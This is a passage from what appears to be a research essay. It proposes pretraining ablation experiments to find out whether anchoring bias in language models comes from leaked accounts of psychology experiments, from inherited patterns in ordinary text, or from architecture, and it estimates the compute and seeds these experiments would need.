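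One pair of models could help separate leakage from inheritance. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) studies a historical language model whose training data stops around 1930. The release, called Talkie, includes a second model with the same architecture and training budget, trained on the modern web. The historical model's data should contain nothing about Asch's or Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, though it could include Pavlov's 1927 book. If the historical model showed anchoring, memory of the experiments could not explain it, but architecture or separate adaptation still could.

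### The experiment that would settle inheritance

To test for inheritance, researchers would have to pretrain the same model with and without text that shows the bias, keeping everything else the same. They could also test for leakage by removing accounts of psychology experiments from the training text of some versions. If the bias had a single source, the results would match one of the last three columns.

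| Pretraining text | Source is leakage | Source is inheritance | Source is architecture or separate adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Bias | Bias | Bias |
| No accounts of the experiments | No bias | Bias | Bias |
| No ordinary text showing the bias | Bias | No bias | Bias |
| Neither kind of text | No bias | No bias | Bias |

For a fifth version, researchers should remove the same amount of unrelated text from the training data, as in the experiment on toxic sentences. They would then need to fine-tune all versions the same way, testing them in plain text beforehand and in chat format afterward. To tell whether a bias comes from the architecture or from separate adaptation, they could keep the network the same and change the statistics of its training data, as Zhu and colleagues did with their numbers.

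The hardest part would be finding the text to remove. Anchoring is harder to filter out than toxic sentences because no single house sale shows it; the bias lies in the relation between many asking prices and sale prices. If a model trained on the filtered text still showed the bias, researchers wouldn't know whether it had another source or the filter had missed too much. Adding text would be easier. Researchers could write millions of invented negotiations in which buyers follow the asking price closely, slightly or not at all, and check whether the model's anchoring on unrelated questions rises accordingly. This would show whether a model can learn anchoring from text, though not how much of the anchoring in existing models came from ordinary text.

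Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 H100 hours, so five versions with three seeds each would take about 300,000. But they also found that adding documents only in the last tenth of pretraining produced most of the benefit, so researchers could use far less compute by adding invented negotiations to copies of one partly trained model.

Such experiments would still need several seeds. For OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2, the standard deviation of bias scores between seeds was about 0.10, averaged across the 32 biases. With three runs per version, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 0.08, so the experiment could easily miss an inherited effect of 0.1.
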